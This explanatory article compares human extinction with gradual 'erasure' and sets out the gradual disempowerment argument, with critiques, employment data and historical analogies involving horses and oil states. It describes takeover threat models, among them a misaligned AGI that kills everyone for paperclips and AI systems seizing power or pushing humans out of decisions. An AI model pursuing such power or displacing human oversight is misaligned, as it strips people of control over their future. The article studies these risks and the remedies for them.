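# Erasure versus extinction, and the choice between technocratic utopia and dystopia

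## What a future without humanity could mean

Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Erasure has no settled technical meaning, but it covers gradual ways humanity could lose its place in the future, whether people lose influence, decline in number, or are left out of the future that others plan. The idea matters most in arguments about artificial intelligence, because AI systems could take over work and decisions without killing anyone. A related dispute is about who gets to choose the future, since technical experts could run either a utopia or a dystopia.

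Two hypothetical futures show the difference between extinction and erasure. In the extinction case, somebody releases an engineered virus that kills every person on Earth within a month. In the erasure case, nobody kills anyone. Firms, courts and ministries gradually hand their decisions to automated systems that do the job better, and couples have fewer children. After two hundred years, a few million people remain. They are comfortable and healthy, but they decide only small personal matters, such as what to have for dinner.

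A plague that killed everyone would deprive some eight billion people of the rest of their lives. Philosophers disagree about whether anything more would be lost. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. People who locate all the harm in the process point out that once nobody is left, nobody can suffer from humanity's absence. Others count the people who would never live, who could number 500 trillion over the next ten million years, according to a figure Torres repeats from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Derek Parfit, a philosopher who took this view, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought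 the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent every later generation from existing.

If a population dwindles from eight billion to a few million without anyone dying early, there is no process of dying to condemn. Somebody who counts future lives can object to the smaller population, but that objection would not apply if the population had stayed at eight billion, all of them happy and none of them with any say in decisions. If something else is wrong with the dwindling, it has to do with who decides, which the word "extinction" doesn't cover.

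"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term than "extinction". It means the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which extinction would cause but which people could also live through. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises that definition as needlessly strict because it excludes a disaster that spreads suffering across the whole planet but that humanity can endure. The dwindling might count as an existential catastrophe if the people in it can never regain their influence and if "potential" includes influence, but both conditions are far from certain.

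Loss of influence also comes in degrees. In relative disempowerment, humans' share of wealth and influence falls, though their living standards may still rise. If an economy grows twentyfold and the human share of income drops from all of it to a tenth, people are twice as rich but have much less influence. In absolute disempowerment, humans can no longer secure what they need or change the course of events. The people in the dwindling are absolutely disempowered despite their comfort, because they eat well only as long as the machines keep supplying them.

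### How it happens and where it ends

Arguments about a future without humanity often fail to separate how it comes about, suddenly or gradually, from its outcome. The table distinguishes them, and its gradual column covers erasure, whatever the outcome.

| Outcome for people | Sudden route | Gradual route |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | The plague: extinction without erasure | Births fall short of deaths until the last person dies: erasure that ends in extinction |
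| Alive but powerless | AI systems, or a few people who control them, seize power: disempowerment without erasure | The dwindling: erasure without extinction |
| Successors in their place | A machine kills everyone and carries on with its own projects: extinction without erasure | Machines or altered descendants take over one role after another: erasure, which ends in extinction only if the last humans die out |

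The rows overlap, because people whose successors have taken over must be dead, powerless or at least sidelined. The table includes the bottom row because opinions about it differ sharply. Some writers welcome succession, the replacement of humans by AI or posthuman beings, as a handover rather than a loss. The table doesn't include erasure from other people's plans. Planners can leave a group out of the future they are designing before anything has happened to that group, while all its members are alive and well.

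The dead-but-gradual cell looks odd at first, since a population that dwindles slowly has plenty of time to do something about it. Critch and Krueger (2020) met the same oddity when defining their terms in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI system "unsurvivable" if its deployment creates conditions that the human species cannot survive. As they recognized, this definition leaves out AI that leads humanity to extinction along a path where people could prevent the end at every point but never do. They granted that this case might be very important, but set it aside and advised careful readers to take "human extinction" in places as short for "involuntary human extinction". That is a sensible choice for a report about engineering, but it excludes the slow cases. "Could prevent" also covers very different levels of difficulty, since a step that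 one generation could reverse in an afternoon might cost its grandchildren most of their income to reverse.

### Extinct, but with heirs

A plague could kill every human and leave nobody behind, or humans could die out while something they made carries on. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes such cases with three terms. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, as the dodo did. Final extinction happens when the species also leaves no successor. In normative extinction, humans have successors, but these lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

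In one of Torres's cases, genetic engineering produces a new species of "posthumans" within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* later die out. Torres classes this as terminal but not final extinction. The same is true if computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines and humans then gradually die out. Another case involves a "misaligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad human-level abilities or better whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. Torres also classes this as terminal but not final extinction, because the machine outlives humanity and so counts as its successor. It is a normative extinction as well, since a universe of paperclips contains nothing that anybody values.

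Torres's definition of "successor" is oddly broad. It covers anything that comes after us, even rats. Final extinction then becomes almost impossible, so the moral questions all fall under normative extinction, and the answers depend on which qualities an heir must have and who decides. Still, the distinction exposes a real ambiguity. Many futurists define "humanity" to include whatever descendants we may have, biological or not, and some require that the descendants have a moral status comparable to ours. On that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish next century without any "human extinction". Two people can therefore both sign a statement against extinction when one wants to keep the species and the other would be glad to see it superseded. Torres, a fierce critic of these futurists, thinks this happens often, but the distinction holds up whether or not it does.

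These terms are hardest to apply to uploaded minds. An upload, or emulation, is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain, in principle with its memories, skills and values. Critch and Krueger ask whether humanity is extinct if no biological humans remain but their emulations continue to operate. They leave the question open because they suspected that the answer would make little difference to most of the safety research available in 2020, though they allowed that it might matter later. This is a little awkward, since they had chosen to write about extinction partly because it was a concrete outcome that people could agree on.

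By the plain biological definition the answer is yes, because no member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In Torres's terms the extinction is terminal but not final, and whether it is normative depends on whether the emulations are conscious, which nobody knows how to check. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also answers yes, but by a longer argument. She starts from cases in which she thinks humanity ends even though the species survives: a single couple outlives a catastrophe and can feed itself and have children, but can never rebuild the population; a virus takes away everyone's power to reason; or every person alive leads a wretched life. If humanity is over in these cases, it must consist of more than living human bodies, and she proposes that it also includes reason, culture and flourishing.

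Finneron-Burns sees that this proposal creates a problem for her. Machines might also reason, make art and flourish, in which case humanity could continue without humans. Bostrom accepts this because he defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, would extend the word to any new kind of moral agent we give rise to. Finneron-Burns disagrees and includes human bodies in her definition. She draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between value from the point of view of the universe and value to us. It may not matter from the universe's point of view which species writes symphonies, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

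This argument seems stronger against machines that engineers build from scratch than against uploads. Someone whose mother had uploaded herself might well still feel kinship with her. It is also unclear whether a dwindled humanity meets the definition. A few million people who think, paint and enjoy their lives appear to meet it, unless flourishing requires some say in how the world goes.

### Death, collapse and loss of control

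Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat having a say as an outcome in its own right in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis dated October 2026. They begin by objecting that "eliminate humanity" lumps together events that differ in what causes them, what survives and whether anyone can recover. They then trace possible paths from AI to disaster and ask, at each step, which barrier would have to fail. They do not estimate how likely any of this is.

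Even if billions of people died, humanity would not be extinct while some survived, and the survivors might be able to recover. Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that support today's global society. It is irreversible only if survivors permanently lose the means to restore enough of that capacity, though what they restore need not resemble today's institutions. Human populations are scattered and some depend little on infrastructure, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction by wrecking global institutions still needs to explain how everyone would die. Permanent disempowerment could occur without any of these disasters, if humans remained numerous and prosperous but lost, for good, any meaningful influence over the direction of civilization.

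Because damage does not run along one scale, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future by three separate features: biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency. The dwindling scores well on survival and close to zero on agency. Its capacity is arguable, because the machines have it. A description of year 200 can't settle whether the loss is permanent. That requires an explanation of why the remaining people have no realistic way to take decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat delegation as disempowerment when people can still change the objectives, replace the system or challenge its decisions.

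They also show where a slow route drops out of a risk estimate. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and E any of the three permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment). Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If, for illustration, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 80%, the first term is 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe, the total is 5%, most of it from the second term. An analyst who looks only at disasters has set that second term to zero, perhaps without noticing. The argument about gradual disempowerment concerns whether it should be well above zero.

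Sienicki and Sienicki give successors less attention. They count biological extinction as existential because they assume it would end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who thinks successors could continue those prospects would have to define continuity and reclassify the outcome.

### Who decides

They acknowledge that their treatment of agency leaves open how influence is spread among people. If a few hundred engineers, executives and officials steered the whole world through AI systems that obeyed them perfectly, humans would still be in charge, even though nearly all people would have no share in that control.

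That future is technocratic because technical experts, and the firms or agencies they work for, shape it without giving anyone else a part in the decision. This is true whether the results are good or bad. If the few hundred cured most diseases and paid everybody a generous income, most people would call the result a utopia. If they used the same machines to watch everybody and punish complaint, people's lives would be very different, but ordinary people would still have no part in the choice. Expertise alone doesn't make a future technocratic. Engineers run the water supply of most cities, but residents can still vote out the council that employs them.

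In AI debates, predictions of utopia and catastrophe often appear together. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies trying to build advanced AI. Torres explains the apparent contradiction by a belief that advanced AI will bring about a techno-utopia if it does not destroy us, so the only way forward is a dangerous one. This is a critic's reconstruction, and Torres concedes that not every signatory thinks this way. But it fits a recognisable pattern, the two-way framing, in which people claim or assume that advanced technology leads either to utopia or to dystopia, with nothing stable in between.

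Framing the future as a choice between technocratic utopia and dystopia invites two objections that are easy to confuse. One is that it leaves out middling futures, in which AI is useful and disruptive but far from either extreme. The other is that it leaves out other people who could decide, so that most people have no part in choosing even the good outcome. These objections are separate because whether a future is technocratic doesn't depend on how good it is.

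## The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument that people could lose their influence without a catastrophe. It argues that this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power. The argument starts with why governments and companies treat people as well as they do today.

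### Why being needed matters

Institutions tend to serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another reason is that institutions can't run without human labour and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far. A king who lets his peasants starve soon has nobody to tax or put in his army, so even if he cares nothing for them, he has a reason to keep them alive and not too angry.

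Being needed gives people something to withhold, but it doesn't guarantee them decent treatment. Slave plantations depended entirely on their workers and treated them brutally. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions serve people fairly well, and that they don't do so automatically.

AI could remove the need for human workers. Power looms and tractors each replaced particular kinds of work, and people moved to other kinds. If AI eventually does nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply than people, there may be no other kinds of work left for them to move to. Anyone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy will doubt this prediction.

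Employers that keep people in the job are then at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a loan officer at one bank reads every application and customers wait a week, while an AI system at a rival bank answers in a minute and makes fewer bad loans. Even if the first bank's directors believe that a person should decide who gets a mortgage, they will lose customers to the second. Countries face similar pressure from rival countries. Firms may also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people to hire and makes AI the better choice sooner.

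Kulveit and colleagues add that some incentives already work against people, and that AI could act on those more effectively too. A company that sells advertising earns more if its users stay up scrolling when they would rather sleep, and a more capable system would be better at keeping them awake.

### The economy, the state and culture

Most people's influence on the economy comes from their wages. They spend their wages on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI does most of the work, wages become a smaller share of the economy, and ordinary customers have less influence on what companies make. Companies can still grow by selling to each other and building more data centres, but less of what they make is for people.

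Governments depend on people for taxes, staff and soldiers. Even repression requires people, and police officers and conscripts can refuse to shoot at a crowd. A government that taxes AI companies, runs its offices with AI and polices its streets with automated surveillance needs much less cooperation from its citizens. It might still hold elections, but its citizens would have less power to make it accept the results.

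The argument about culture is more speculative. Songs, customs and beliefs have so far spread only through people, so a custom that killed everyone who adopted it wouldn't spread far. AI systems can write new material, choose what people see and keep them company. Ideas could then spread because they suit the systems or the companies that run them, even if they don't benefit people. Relying on people to spread culture was never much of a safeguard, though, since harmful customs such as foot-binding lasted for centuries.

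People have often used one of these systems to repair another. Factory workers who couldn't vote could still strike, and strikes helped win them votes and labour laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the same connections could work in reverse, so that losing influence in one system makes it harder to resist losing it in the others.

An accountant who loses her job to an AI system can't strike, because nobody needs her work. She asks her government to tax the AI companies, but it gets much of its revenue from them and fears they will move abroad. She tries to win over her neighbours, but they get their news and much of their companionship from AI products and are fond of them. If the government does pass the tax and pays her an income from it, she can eat, but she now depends on the government for support and no longer helps fund it through her taxes.

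### A higher income and a smaller share

People could get richer while their share of the economy's income shrinks. In an example with invented numbers, an economy produces 100 units of income a year. Households receive 70 of them, and their income grows by 2% a year. The other 30 go to AI-run businesses that reinvest what they earn, and their income grows by 20% a year.

| Year | Household income | Other income | Household share |
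|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 77 | 75 | 51% |
| 10 | 85 | 186 | 31% |
| 20 | 104 | 1,150 | 8% |

After 20 years, households have 49% more than they started with, but 8% of the total. This disempowerment is relative, so a family that looked only at its own bank balance would see nothing wrong. The outcome depends heavily on how fast the other income grows. At 5% a year instead of 20%, households would still have 57% of the total after 20 years.

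A falling share of income doesn't by itself leave people in need, or even powerless, so relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if something else goes wrong. Farmers in rich countries, for example, earn a tiny part of national income and still win generous subsidies.

One possibility is that people need something scarce that AI businesses also want. Suppose households rent all their land, and households and AI businesses spend the same fraction of their income on rent. The households' share of the land then falls with their share of income, from 70% to 8%. They end up with 88% less land, even though they are 49% richer on paper. The same could happen with energy or water. Families who own their land are safe from this as long as the law protects their title, and a government could reserve farmland for food. So for this to harm people, they would also have to lose the law's protection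 or the power to change the law.

They could lose that power while staying comfortable, as the dwindling population in the previous section did. The loss would be permanent only if they had no realistic way to regain it.

Extinction is further off still. Kulveit and colleagues think that sufficiently disempowered people might be unable to feed themselves. But keeping people alive would get cheaper relative to the size of the economy. In the illustration, households' entire original income of 70 units is less than 6% of the economy's output in year 20, and supporting a small reserve of humans would cost far less. Everyone dies only if whoever controls the resources won't spend even that much and no group anywhere can support itself, or if people have too few children for too long. The conclusion Kulveit and colleagues draw doesn't depend on extinction, because they count permanent disempowerment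 as an existential catastrophe in itself.

### A slow build-up to a sudden collapse

Gradual harm could also end in sudden collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could destroy humanity's prospects. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event does so, such as a superintelligence turning the world into paperclips. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

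Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everybody. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

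Kasirzadeh identifies three differences between the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. In decisive scenarios, the trouble starts with one superintelligent system, reaches nearly every part of society and accelerates in one direction. In accumulative scenarios, it starts with many ordinary AI systems, spreads along particular connections, such as from trading software to banks, and gradually uses up society's capacity to correct itself. Her distinction challenges how some philosophers define existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, whom she quotes, takes it to be a single decisive event, which would exclude accumulative scenarios.

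Her scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* both develop slowly, but they end differently. Hers ends suddenly, when the power stations and banks stop working. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work better than ever, though less and less for people. Only their scenario is erasure from start to finish.

The weakest part of her argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can become a global one, as COVID-19 showed. This explains why a collapse would spread but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and the world recovered from COVID-19.

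### Would people put up with it?

Workers and voters who foresaw any of this might resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both papers for neglecting this possibility and for several other omissions, though some of his criticisms are stronger than others.

Jedlička's broadest charge is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The charge doesn't fit Kulveit and colleagues very well. In their account, managers and ministers hand decisions to AI because they fear falling behind other managers and ministers, which is a social pressure. They also propose remedies, which would be pointless if they thought the outcome was fixed. But he has a point that they take continued progress in AI for granted and pay little attention to how people might slow it.

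He also claims that both papers describe only positive feedback, which speeds up a change, and no negative feedback to slow it. This is too strong a claim about Kasirzadeh's paper. Her diagram of the accumulative route zigzags to show partial recoveries, and she asks how to spot when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. But she never describes a recovery in detail, and when citizens in her account resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it.

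Jedlička's strongest objection is that both papers show society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. Yet Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests, riots and wars. A fairer complaint is that these come only after the blackout and only make things worse, so nobody in her 2040 organises in time to achieve anything. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues touch on revolt, but they assume that AI-enhanced security forces would keep it in check, so he and they disagree about whether resistance would succeed.

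Jedlička's historical examples don't settle that. The Luddites smashed machines in English textile districts in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but by his own account the direct effects were often short-lived. The American screenwriters' campaign of 2023, when a union used strikes and bargaining to demand protective rules on AI, is a better example for him. But studios bargain with writers because they need scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away that kind of power. Resistance therefore has a better chance while employers still need the people resisting. Jedlička notes that the workers under threat this time are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier ones.

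Another objection is that the gradual scenarios assume AI will spread at about the same pace everywhere. Kasirzadeh doesn't assume this, because the world economy in her scenario has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one with separate technologies. The objection is more serious for Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that the loss of human influence would be global and permanent. The European Union, which has strong labour protections and stricter AI laws, might choose to adopt AI more slowly and rely more on people. The argument holds worldwide only if that choice would put the EU at a severe competitive disadvantage. The EU might tolerate falling behind in income, but it would not tolerate being unable to defend itself.

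Jedlička also thinks both papers leave out the psychology of living with AI. Children and lonely adults may become attached to AI companions, and some might grow into a political bloc of "AI-loyalists". Other people may rebel because they feel a machine is telling them what to do, a response psychologists call reactance. Attachment supports the disempowerment argument, since people who love their AI companions are unlikely to vote to restrict them. Reactance could work against it, and he doesn't estimate which would be stronger.

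He derives the idea of a "social singularity" from this. The technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as runaway self-improvement. A social singularity happens when people's expectation of that threshold becomes strong enough to redirect AI development, whether or not the threshold is ever reached. A bank run is similar, because customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A widely believed warning about AI could have the opposite effect and prevent what it predicts.

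This makes uninterrupted disempowerment less likely, but Jedlička doesn't claim to rule it out. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that governments could suppress the unrest and emerge stronger. He presents his mechanisms as additional possibilities, not a forecast.

### Owners, voters and assistants

People might not need to rebel if they own the AI businesses. The illustration above rests on the unstated assumption that the income of these businesses never reaches households. If households own the businesses, they have a claim on all 1,254 units in year 20, and there is no loss.

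One reply is that most people own very little. If a small minority holds nearly all the shares, that minority keeps control and everyone else loses it. Another reply is that ownership could become nominal. Owners who overrule their AI managers would earn less than owners who don't, so over time most of the wealth would belong to owners who don't intervene. But many people with pension funds already leave every business decision to strangers, and they are protected because the law obliges those strangers to act for them and courts enforce it. Owners are safe for as long as the courts keep enforcing that duty, which depends on the state.

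Voters could try to protect their interests by banning AI from certain decisions or taxing it heavily, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would still constrain the state once it no longer depended on its citizens' work. A president who ignores an election today risks strikes, resignations and soldiers who won't obey. The president would risk much less if AI systems replaced those workers and soldiers.

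This seems too cynical about how democracies work day to day. Most officials obey the law without calculating what would happen if they didn't, and rich countries pay pensions to millions of people whose labour they no longer need. But those pensioners vote alongside children and grandchildren who still work, so they still have leverage. Oil states, whose governments can fund themselves without relying on their citizens' labour, come closer to a real test.

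The third way to stay in control would be to give everyone an AI assistant that acts in their interest. It could read a thousand-page bill overnight and negotiate with a company's AI on equal terms. Kulveit and colleagues want people to develop AI delegates of this kind, but they don't think that making each AI system obey its user would be enough. For example, an assistant that loyally served the directors of either of the two banks would advise them to automate, because otherwise they would lose their business. Both assistants would be right, but following their advice would produce an outcome that neither board wanted. To avoid it, the assistants would have to help their users reach binding agreements with each other.

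Depending on an assistant may also weaken the person who uses it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a mathematical model from August 2026, gives a way to measure this. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's disempowerment at time t as

Disempowerment(t) = V(alone, at the start) − expected V(t)

Here V is how much of what a person originally wanted they can get. The first term is what they could have achieved at the start without an adviser, and the second is what they can expect after taking advice for a while. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, people can guarantee themselves less if they stop listening to it. The formula includes the good a benevolent adviser does, so a person could be better off overall and still be in trouble if the adviser disappeared. The model leaves out the possibility that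 advice changes what people want.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on removing a stain has lost nothing. Deference does harm when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. Competition again connects this to the larger argument. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, but their output reflects human values less faithfully, those teams could still take over important work, and human values would lose ground even with a human present at every step.

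### What has happened to young workers

If AI were already making employers need people less, employment data should show it. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records up to June 2026. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then compares their employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

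Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group of young workers was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its old size instead of 110%). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

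The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. Layoffs contribute little, and pay has barely changed. The gap is largest in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks. Where people mostly use AI to help them work, employment has held steady or grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be good at the textbook knowledge beginners bring, but less good at what people learn through years of experience.

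Remote work is a rival explanation for the decline in early-career hiring, since many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. According to the University of Warwick's summary, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, the decline fits the rise of remote and hybrid work better than the adoption of AI. Perhaps beginners are harder to train remotely.

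The timing supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay on their findings, reports that junior workers' share of new hires began to fall in early 2022 and was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries when ChatGPT came out. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also notes that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely, though it suggests AI may matter more in future. Temple University (2026) describes a study in which the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

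Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work. They add that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, so the later fall was more than an after-effect of the pandemic. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the losses are worst where AI replaces tasks. But they admit that the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, that it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and that some trends started before ChatGPT. They describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

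Remote work seems a good explanation for how the fall began, but a less convincing one for why the gap kept widening into 2026. AI may well be partly responsible, but even if it were entirely responsible, that would only slightly support the disempowerment argument. Employers might need fewer beginners, but nobody has shown that workers as a whole have lost bargaining power, let alone that governments or culture have stopped responding to people. The strong overall employment figures don't refute the argument either, because it concerns AI that can do nearly everything. Stronger evidence for the argument would be a lasting fall in workers' share of national income, along with signs that governments were paying less attention to them.

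How the gap opened does matter for resistance, though. When a company dismisses a thousand people, they have a grievance, know each other and may have a union. The thousand graduates a company quietly doesn't hire are scattered, and most will never know which job they would have had.

### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues begin with measurement, because a slow loss is easy to miss. Economists already track how income divides between labour and capital, and a separate figure for AI's share would show whether people were losing ground to machines. Other measures could track how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also measure how much widely viewed cultural material AI produces, and check whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow and whether elections still change policy. Kasirzadeh wants similar monitoring for accumulative risks,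 with separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks at once. She would keep central, international oversight for the most advanced AI.

A second set of remedies would limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require a person to make certain critical decisions, or restrict the assets that AI systems may own. Such rules would stop competition from pushing people out of those roles if rivals had to follow them too. In the banking example, requiring both banks to employ loan officers would remove the second bank's advantage. A foreign bank could still undercut them both, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think these measures need international coordination. The rules would also require people to give up cheaper and sometimes better services.

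Governments could also tax the income that AI generates and distribute the revenue to people. In the illustration, restoring households to 70% of income in year 20 would take a tax of about 67% on everything the AI businesses earn, even if the tax did nothing to slow their growth. Households would be far richer than before, but about 88% of their income would come from the government, so they would be safe only while they could control it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using some of the revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors, which might preserve a little of people's leverage as well as their income.

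The next set of proposals would make people better at steering institutions. Kulveit and colleagues want democratic procedures that work faster and represent people better, so that public decisions can keep up with automated ones. They would require AI systems to produce work that people can understand, since nobody can challenge a decision they can't follow. Better forecasting tools would let voters see a policy's likely effects before it became hard to reverse. New bargaining tools could help groups reach the kind of agreement the two banks needed.

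Kulveit and colleagues' last proposal is a research programme on how a whole society of people, companies, governments and AI systems could keep serving human interests when it no longer needs human labour. They don't claim to know how to do this. Most technical work on AI safety has the narrower aim of making one system do what its designers or users intend.

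## Horses, oil states and falling birth rates as tests of the argument

No society has ever run without human labour, so nobody can test the disempowerment argument directly, but there are three partial comparisons. American farmers stopped needing horses within about forty years. Some governments have lived on oil money for decades and could do without much of their citizens' tax. In many countries people have too few children to replace themselves, so their populations could shrink a long way without anyone dying early.

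### Horses on American farms

The disempowerment argument depends on workers running out of other jobs to move to, which hasn't happened with earlier machines. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role in production would shrink, just as tractors had reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

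Horses did well for much of the industrial age. The number on American farms nearly doubled between 1880 and 1910, while railways and steam engines were spreading fast. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a reassessment of Leontief's comparison, points out that horses were still indispensable in 1910 for farming, transport and even war. Anyone judging by the record up to then could have concluded that machines were good for horses.

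The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at more than 25 million in 1920, according to USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, a report on the 1959 agricultural census. The later figures here come from *Horses and Mules*, a USDA table from the same census.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1920 | more than 25 |
| 1945 | 11.6 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1954 | 4.1 |
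| 1959 | just under 3 |

That is a fall of about 88% in 39 years, and it sped up towards the end. Four in five farms had a horse or mule in 1930, but fewer than one in three did in 1959.

Unlike horses, which had only their muscles to offer when tractors took over ploughing, people can switch to work that needs thought. But Leontief wrote in 1982 that, whereas earlier machines had replaced muscle, computers were taking over the work of the nervous system, in offices and services as well as in factories. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reproduces the passage.

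He seemed to be right at the time. American unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next, and in 1982 it passed 10%. But that trend then ended, so the comparison failed as a forecast about the computers of the 1980s. It could still hold for AI that does nearly all cognitive work. People kept finding jobs over the next four decades, which is reassuring about the machines of that period. But by 1910 horses had also stayed in work through decades of new machines, before engines replaced them.

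Leontief also used horses to show how labour productivity figures can mislead. Economists usually calculate labour productivity by dividing output by the number of workers or hours worked. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) applied this measure to farms where tractors were replacing horses. If a farm that used to need ten horses now grows the same harvest with two, its output per horse has risen fivefold, even though horses do less of the work. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers still need workers.

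Human numbers don't depend on employers the way horse numbers depended on owners, because nobody needs an employer's consent to have a child. A farmer who bought a tractor could sell his horses and stop breeding them. The horses had no property, savings or pensions, and they couldn't vote, organise or object. The 88% figure is therefore evidence of how quickly demand for a kind of worker can vanish, not a forecast of the human population.

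Property, votes and unions are real protections, but they might not hold if people's labour lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. The example of horses is no evidence either way, because horses never had such protections.

Horse numbers later recovered in part. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* cites a 2002 census count of 3.7 million equids (a group that includes donkeys) on American farms, 19.3% more than in 1997. An estimate that also covers horses kept elsewhere is 9.2 million. People now keep most of these animals for riding, sport or company, and many of them surely have easier lives than a plough horse did. But their number depends on how many people want to keep, and the comfortable people in the dwindling population are in much the same position.

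### Governments that live on oil

Oil states test a different premise, that a government which needs its citizens less will give them less attention. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their revenue is rent, meaning income from owning something scarce, and foreigners usually pay it. Oil states test the premise only partly, because oil revenue can replace taxes but these governments still need human soldiers and clerks.

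Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured reliance on oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of the economy. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been five years before. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its profits rarely go straight to the state.

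The effect was much weaker in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new field that exports $10 billion of oil a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He noted that large discoveries seemed to do no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

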